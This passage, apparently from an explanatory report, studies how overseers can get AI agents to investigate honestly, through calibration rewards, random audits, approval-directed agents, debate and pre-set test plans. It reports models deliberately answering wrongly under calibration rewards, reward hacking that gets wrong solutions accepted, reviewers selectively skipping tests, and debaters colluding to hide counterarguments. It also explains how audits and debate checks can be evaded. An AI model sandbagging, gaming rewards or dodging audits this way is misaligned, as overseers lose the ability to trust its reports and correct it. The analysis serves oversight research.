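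In the main experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B answered questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared it with a version trained only to give correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

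| Training and prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 |
| Correctness reward, prompted to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 |
| Calibration reward, without the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 |

The calibration reward greatly improved the model's confidence estimates, but there was little sign that it made the model investigate more. Most of the extra text was an analysis of how sure the model should be, which it wrote after giving its answer. Apart from that analysis, it used only 21 more tokens than the model trained for correctness, and it was no more accurate. It also had no way to look up the missing paragraphs, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reward would have led it to do so.

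Under this formula, a model that honestly states its probability p of being correct expects a reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Raising p from 80% to 90% therefore adds 0.17 to the expected reward, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. A plain correctness reward would add 0.10 in both cases. This suggests that the calibration term would increase the incentive to check an answer that is probably right and reduce the incentive to make progress on a very hard question.

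Giving calibration more weight makes this worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the calibration term counts for more than correctness, a model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. When calibration has twice the weight of correctness, an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

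This behaviour appeared in a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the double weight. On questions with missing paragraphs, its accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training for correctness alone. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

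When the model chooses which claim the developer scores, this limits how far the developer can raise k to outweigh the model's other aims. The software review avoids this problem because the principal always asks whether the update has the fault, so the reviewer can't substitute an easier claim.

Developers can also reward the inquiry more directly. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a method for training search agents, adds a bonus of 0.5% of the answer's reward for each tool call, up to 15%. Answers that earn no reward get no bonus, because an unconditional bonus could encourage redundant searches. But each call counts regardless of its purpose, so a selective agent could collect the bonus by running harmless searches.

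*StartLux-Decision* (2026) comes closer to rewarding the value of a computation. Its training rewards reasoning for improving a probabilistic decision, gives extra weight to errors near the thresholds where decisions change, and penalises excessive length.

A model may not learn when to investigate even if each investigation reduces its reward. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), the model Qwen3-8B had to read data files without knowing their format. It could test features of the format first or run its code straight away, and each step reduced the reward for a correct answer. After reinforcement learning, the model always tested first, even when running the code reduced the reward relatively little. When the researchers also gave it estimates of the likely format, based on the file's name, its choices varied with the size of the reductions, and its average reward rose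 from 0.259 to 0.268. Calibrated estimates can therefore help an agent make better choices about what to investigate when it has no reason to avoid the answer.

### Missing outcomes, unknown stakes and easy questions

A principal can score a forecast only if she learns what happened. In *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023), the true state becomes known at the end of every round. In the software review, however, she may never learn whether a rejected update was faulty. If she penalized only forecasts about shipped updates, a reviewer that cared only about its score could avoid every penalty by calling all the code faulty, because no updates would ship.

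Giving the reviewer a share of her payoff avoids that problem, because the reviewer earns nothing from a rejection, whether or not the code was faulty. But this scheme still depends on her discovering the faults in the code she ships. Suppose she discovers only half of them and pays for the rest as if the code were sound. The test then adds only 0.15w to the reviewer's expected payment, instead of 0.9w. To outweigh the loss of 0.3, w would have to exceed 2, so she would have to pay the reviewer more than twice what she appears to earn.

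The agent's stake in the decision must also be small enough for the reward to outweigh it. If the reviewer gained 10 from each release instead of 1, the minimum weight would rise from 1.43 to 14.3. The principal can lower the minimum weight by compensating the reviewer for rejections. If the stake is 1 and she pays 0.9 for each rejection, the remaining stake is 0.1 and the minimum weight falls to 0.14. If she overestimates the stake and pays 1.5, the reviewer gains more from a rejection than from a release and has a reason to exaggerate the risk.

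Boutilier proves that if the decision maker knows each of the expert's possible gains to within δ, he can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. If he can refuse to forecast, she may have to offer him as much as the largest difference between what he could gain from two decisions. This is a serious problem with an AI whose aims she doesn't know, because she has no upper limit on its stake from which to calculate the payment for an honest report or for giving a forecast at all.

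A very large weight causes the opposite problem. At k = 10, the test is worth 2.1 − 0.3 = 1.8 to the reviewer, so the reviewer would give up as much as 1.8 to run it, although the result is worth only 0.9 to the principal. The two values match at a weight of about 5.7, but only for this update and this test.

Suppose another possible fault has a 1% chance of being present and would cost the principal 150. Testing for it is worth 1.5 to her, more than the ordinary test. But it reduces the expected fine by only 0.0099k, because the reviewer can already predict "no fault" with little error. If each test costs the reviewer 0.1, the reviewer will run the ordinary test only if the weight k is above 1.9, and the test for the rare fault only if k is above 11. At a weight of 5.7, the reviewer would run the ordinary test and skip the one worth more to the principal.

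Giving the reviewer a share of the principal's payoff would give it the right priorities, because her payoff reflects what each fault would cost her. But the reviewer would then have to be liable for a share of the 150, which may be more than she can make it pay.

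## Overseeing the choice of inquiries

A principal who can't find the right reward can try to supervise the agent's choice of inquiries directly. The overseer, who may be the principal herself, would need a record of the inquiries the agent made and those it could have made, an independent estimate of what the skipped ones were worth, the power to require those inquiries, and checks the agent can't predict.

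Software can log every test a reviewer runs, but a complete record also needs the tests it could have run, and someone has to list those. The reviewer could leave the simulation off that list, and the principal could include only the tests she knows about.

The estimate is unreliable if the agent supplies its inputs. In the software review, a perfect test is worth 3p to the principal when the chance of a fault, p, is at most 40%. If that chance is 30%, the test is worth 0.9. If the reviewer falsely reports 5%, the test appears to be worth only 0.15, so a principal who would have to pay 0.5 for it will agree to skip it. She could use the average fault rate instead, but then she would undervalue the test for an unusually risky update.

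The principal can order a simulation too late, for example when it takes a week and the release is tomorrow. The reviewer may also run the simulation badly if no one else knows how to run it. If the principal checks every tenth update, the reviewer can run the simulation on those and skip it on the rest. Choosing updates at random prevents this only if the reviewer can't recognise the ones she will check. Betley and colleagues' models showed less bias when they were told in the prompt that the task was an evaluation, so it is safer for the principal to choose what to check from real work after the reviewer has finished.

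### Random audits

Suppose the principal picks 10% of the skipped tests at random, runs them herself, and uses the results to decide what ships. The reviewer still gets 97% of updates released if it always skips the test, compared with 70% if it always runs it. The audits alone therefore don't stop it from skipping.

Now suppose she also imposes a penalty F for each skipped test she audits. If she audits a share a of them, skipping stops paying when

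$$F\;>\;\frac{0.3\,(1-a)}{a}$$

At 10%, the penalty must exceed 2.7, which equals the reviewer's gain from nearly three releases. The table's last column does not include what the audits cost her.

| Share of skipped tests audited | Penalty needed per audited skip | Principal expects per update if the reviewer still skips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.7 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 0.73 |
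| 50% | 0.3 | 0.95 |

As with scoring rules, the principal has to know the reviewer's stake. If the reviewer gained 10 from each release, the penalty at a 10% audit rate would have to exceed 27.

An audit reveals what the skipped test would have found, but not why the reviewer skipped it, so the penalty also applies to innocent omissions. If the test costs the principal 1, a loyal reviewer should skip it. But skipping now carries an expected penalty of 0.27, so a reviewer that cares about both her payoff and the penalty will run the test, leaving her 0.1 worse off each time. A reviewer that doesn't know how to run the test will still skip it and be penalized.

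Innocent omissions can easily outnumber selective ones. In the earlier example, only 20 of 20,000 omissions were selective. Auditing 10% would produce about 2,000 penalties, of which two would be for selective omissions. Penalising only the skips where the audit finds a fault doesn't solve this, because a fault is just as likely after an innocent skip. (It would also raise the necessary penalty to 9.)

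Audits are useful even without a penalty. After 100 of them, the principal will have found about 30 faults that the reviewer would have let through, and she can order the test for every future update. But she could easily miss a rare and expensive fault. If one is present in 1% of updates, 100 audits will miss it 37% of the time.

### Approving the agent's own reasoning

To penalise only bad omissions, an overseer has to judge the decision to skip a test by what the agent knew at the time. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents around such judgements. His agent takes whichever action it predicts its overseer would rate most highly after long consideration. Making that prediction takes computation, so the agent must also decide which calculations to run. Christiano suggested that it should make these decisions in the same way, running a calculation because the overseer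 would rate that choice highly.

He argued that this could work better than seeking approval only for final actions. An overseer will sometimes rate a bad action highly because she doesn't understand it, and an agent that searches for highly rated actions may find it. She wouldn't approve of a search for her own mistakes, so an agent that needed her approval for each step of its thinking wouldn't run one. And if her ratings are coherent, a series of steps she approves of should produce behaviour she approves of.

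Working out whether the overseer would approve of a calculation is itself a calculation, so the proposal seems to lead to a regress. Christiano replied that agents with goals have the same problem. A program moves data because that is its next instruction, without first calculating whether doing so serves its goal. At some level any agent follows fixed rules, and the overseer can approve those rules instead of each step.

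This ends the regress, but selective inquiry can continue below the level she examines. Suppose the reviewer skips long simulations whenever the quick checks pass. If she never considers that habit, it can affect every release without her approval.

She may also be unable to evaluate the reasoning she is supposed to approve. One reader objected that approving internal steps only moves her errors down a level. One reply was that she should ideally be smarter than the process proposing the steps, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

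Christiano later argued that she needs to know only what the agent knows. If a diamond is in one of two boxes, she can rate the agent's choice by asking which box was more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence and the time it had to think. Similarly, she could judge the decision to skip a test without knowing whether the code has a fault. But if the reviewer has noticed something she doesn't know about that makes this update riskier, she might approve a skip she would otherwise reject. Christiano regarded it as a key open question whether AI assistants could help people understand everything their AI systems understand.

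The principal's ratings must also reflect how much is at stake. In another of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will collapse. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the agent will drive across, because that is the action most likely to be best. In the software review, if the test takes a little effort, skipping it turns out to be best for the 70% of updates that are sound. A principal who rated each decision this way would teach even an obedient reviewer to skip the test.

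### Letting an opponent raise the question

An overseer who can't evaluate the agent's choices without help could use a second AI to challenge them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue opposing sides before a human judge and the winner earns the reward. In the software review, an AI rewarded for arguing against the release would have a reason to mention that nobody had run the simulation.

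*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer. In the experiments with human advisers reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), many of the judge's errors in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence. An opponent in a debate can point that evidence out, though the 2023 paper cautions that debate may not bring out everything the debaters know. If a test was skipped, neither debater knows the result, so the opponent can only argue that the test is worth running.

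If the opponent earns a reward whenever it persuades the judge that something is missing, it may list every omitted check, however trivial. The judge then has to estimate how much each check matters, which is the problem she wanted help with.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical paper on how much of a long argument someone has to check. In its protocol, one debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Her opponent, Bob, either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or disputes one of the smaller claims. Suppose Alice's main claim is true if most published papers support it, and she says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she counts as support. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching an error by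 checking one of her supporting papers at random. With ten random checks, his chance is at least 94%.

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one bad paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him win by pointing this out. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the first case. If claims break down into smaller claims through d levels, Bob catches a false argument with probability at least

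$$\rho^{-d}$$

each time they run the debate. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is at least once in 1,024 runs on average, whereas a full check of 99 claims at every level would cover about 9.5 billion. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol which treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better.

These savings are much smaller for a claim that software has no fault, because one faulty part makes the whole claim false. If one of 50 modules is faulty, checking one module at random finds the fault 2% of the time. In that case ρ is 50, so the argument is about as sensitive as an argument with 50 parts can be.

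The protocol also assumes that Alice's smaller claims, if all answered correctly, would settle the main one. If a reviewer leaves out the claim "the simulation finds no fault", someone has to notice that the list is incomplete. Li, Xun and colleagues describe a similar requirement in social science. A research agent shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and then choose the most surprising one to analyse, but the person assigning the project may never say so.

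Some omitted work takes more resources than either debater has. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a debater splits an easy question into claims so hard that the opponent can't find the flaw, even knowing that there is one. In its protocol, the opponent only has to assign probabilities to the claims, and an honest opponent can still win against a false argument. But if neither side can run the simulation, an honest opponent will put the chance of a fault at 30%, as the reviewer did. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge may need to read very little of a debate to decide it correctly, but this doesn't reduce the resources needed to run the missing simulation.

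### What experiments on debate have found

A critic can help a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI models propose answers to programming and logic problems. A critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model then judged it. The critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so one extra reading of a review might be enough to show an overseer what it leaves out.

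Debate can also make training more reliable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to get wrong solutions accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers limited it to 150 words, which left less room to explain a complicated objection.

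Debate can also help human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single adviser didn't help, and results for AI judges were mixed. However, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that devices such as jargon and extra length shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The study included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such devices may be smaller.

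These experiments tested whether judges could recognise a correct answer, not whether an opponent would ask for an investigation that nobody had done. In the debates that Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues used, both sides argued about a detective story from a set of facts they couldn't add to.

Even when a debate is honest and reaches the right verdict, a debater can be selective about what it investigates. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an AI that must find any marked item in a list. The AI can search one half of the list more often than the other and still return a marked item every time, but its choice affects which one the overseer sees. Similarly, a debater might prove that a bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also suggests poor maintenance.

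As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a debater whose estimates are biased in the same direction over many rounds. Checking 100 rounds together can reveal a bias a tenth as large as checking one round can, but it takes more work from the judge. This limits one way of slanting estimates, but it wouldn't by itself reveal that a debater had avoided a question.

### When both sides miss the same thing

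Debate can't expose an omission that both debaters overlook. Suppose each debater overlooks an important test in 20% of reviews. Both will miss it in 4% of reviews if their oversights are independent, but in 16% if the second debater misses it in 80% of the cases where the first does.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Choosing models from different developers may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. Mahran's result about monitors suggests that a second system helps only if it notices something the first one misses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes that a panel can't by itself expose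 errors that all its members endorse.

The success of Elasky and colleagues' critics shows that a model can still find faults in another copy's answers when its job is to judge them. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for making AI agents' decisions auditable, recommends giving critics separate contexts and an explicit goal of finding faults. It warns that copies of the same model tend to agree too soon when only their roles differ.

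The two debaters may also share an aim. If both want the update released, the opponent can argue hard about minor points and never mention the simulation. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat this as a form of exploration hacking, in which debaters avoid good counterarguments that they don't want people to know about. One check they propose is to keep training the opponent while leaving the first debater unchanged. If the first debater's reward barely falls, the opponent probably wasn't holding back much. But if the opponent never tries the argument during this extra training either, the reward won't fall, and the check will miss the omission.

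Buhl and colleagues don't think a strong safety argument based on debate is possible yet. Their sketch of such an argument covers only settings that can tolerate some errors, and a single skipped test could be very harmful in a setting that can't.

### Fixing the plan in advance

An overseer can limit the agent's choices by deciding on the tests before the agent starts. Scientists do something similar when they register a study's methods in advance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues registered their experiment, planned for 400 participants and reported where they departed from the plan, so readers can see whether they changed the plan after the results came in.

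Fixing the number of checks in advance would have protected the principal from the reviewer that stopped checking at a convenient moment. The table shows the results of doing this in that example, where half the updates were faulty.

| Number of checks | Updates shipped | Principal expects per update |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer decides when to stop | 83.3% | 0 |
| 5, fixed in advance | 50% | 0.21 |
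| 25, fixed in advance | 50% | 0.62 |

It matters who writes the plan, because a reviewer that could write its own would propose testing only one of the three modules, follow that plan faithfully, and get the same 83.3% of updates shipped.

A fixed plan also prevents a loyal reviewer from following up a surprising result. If the fourth check reveals an unfamiliar error, a new test may be more useful than the fifth planned check. The principal could stop the reviewer from dropping unwelcome tests but let it add new ones. That would bring back some of the stopping problem, because the reviewer could keep adding checks until the evidence favoured release. The principal could instead decide in advance which findings trigger further tests, as far as she can foresee them.

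### Questions an overseer wants left alone

Sometimes an overseer wants an agent not to investigate something. *Epistemic exclusion*, an entry on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, describes a hypothetical limit that would stop an AI from modelling some part of the world, or allow it to use only restricted models. For instance, a developer might forbid detailed models of human minds, so that the AI couldn't use them to manipulate its programmers or harm minds it had simulated.

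The value of computation doesn't capture every reason to exclude an inquiry. An inquiry that would improve a decision may still be forbidden because it would be harmful in itself or because of what else the agent could do with the result. For example, a detailed model of the principal might help a reviewer explain faults to her, but it might also help the reviewer persuade her to ship.

Such limits are hard to impose because facts are connected. *Epistemic exclusion* gives the example of forbidding an AI to model someone's basement. If training still rewards accurate predictions about everything else, the AI might build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. It is also hard to see how to build a good mathematician that never learns whether 333 is prime, because it would have to avoid noticing the result of multiplying 3 by 111.

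*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* discusses a more speculative use, keeping an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences that might exploit it. It accepts that this exclusion is logically possible but argues that making the AI resistant to exploitation would be more practical.

An overseer who excludes a question has to remove it from her audits too, or she will penalise the agent for obeying her. A selective agent could take advantage of this by proposing exclusions. For example, a reviewer that favours releases might propose excluding the simulation because it uses customers' private data. The privacy concern could be real, and the overseer would have to weigh it against the faults she would no longer find.
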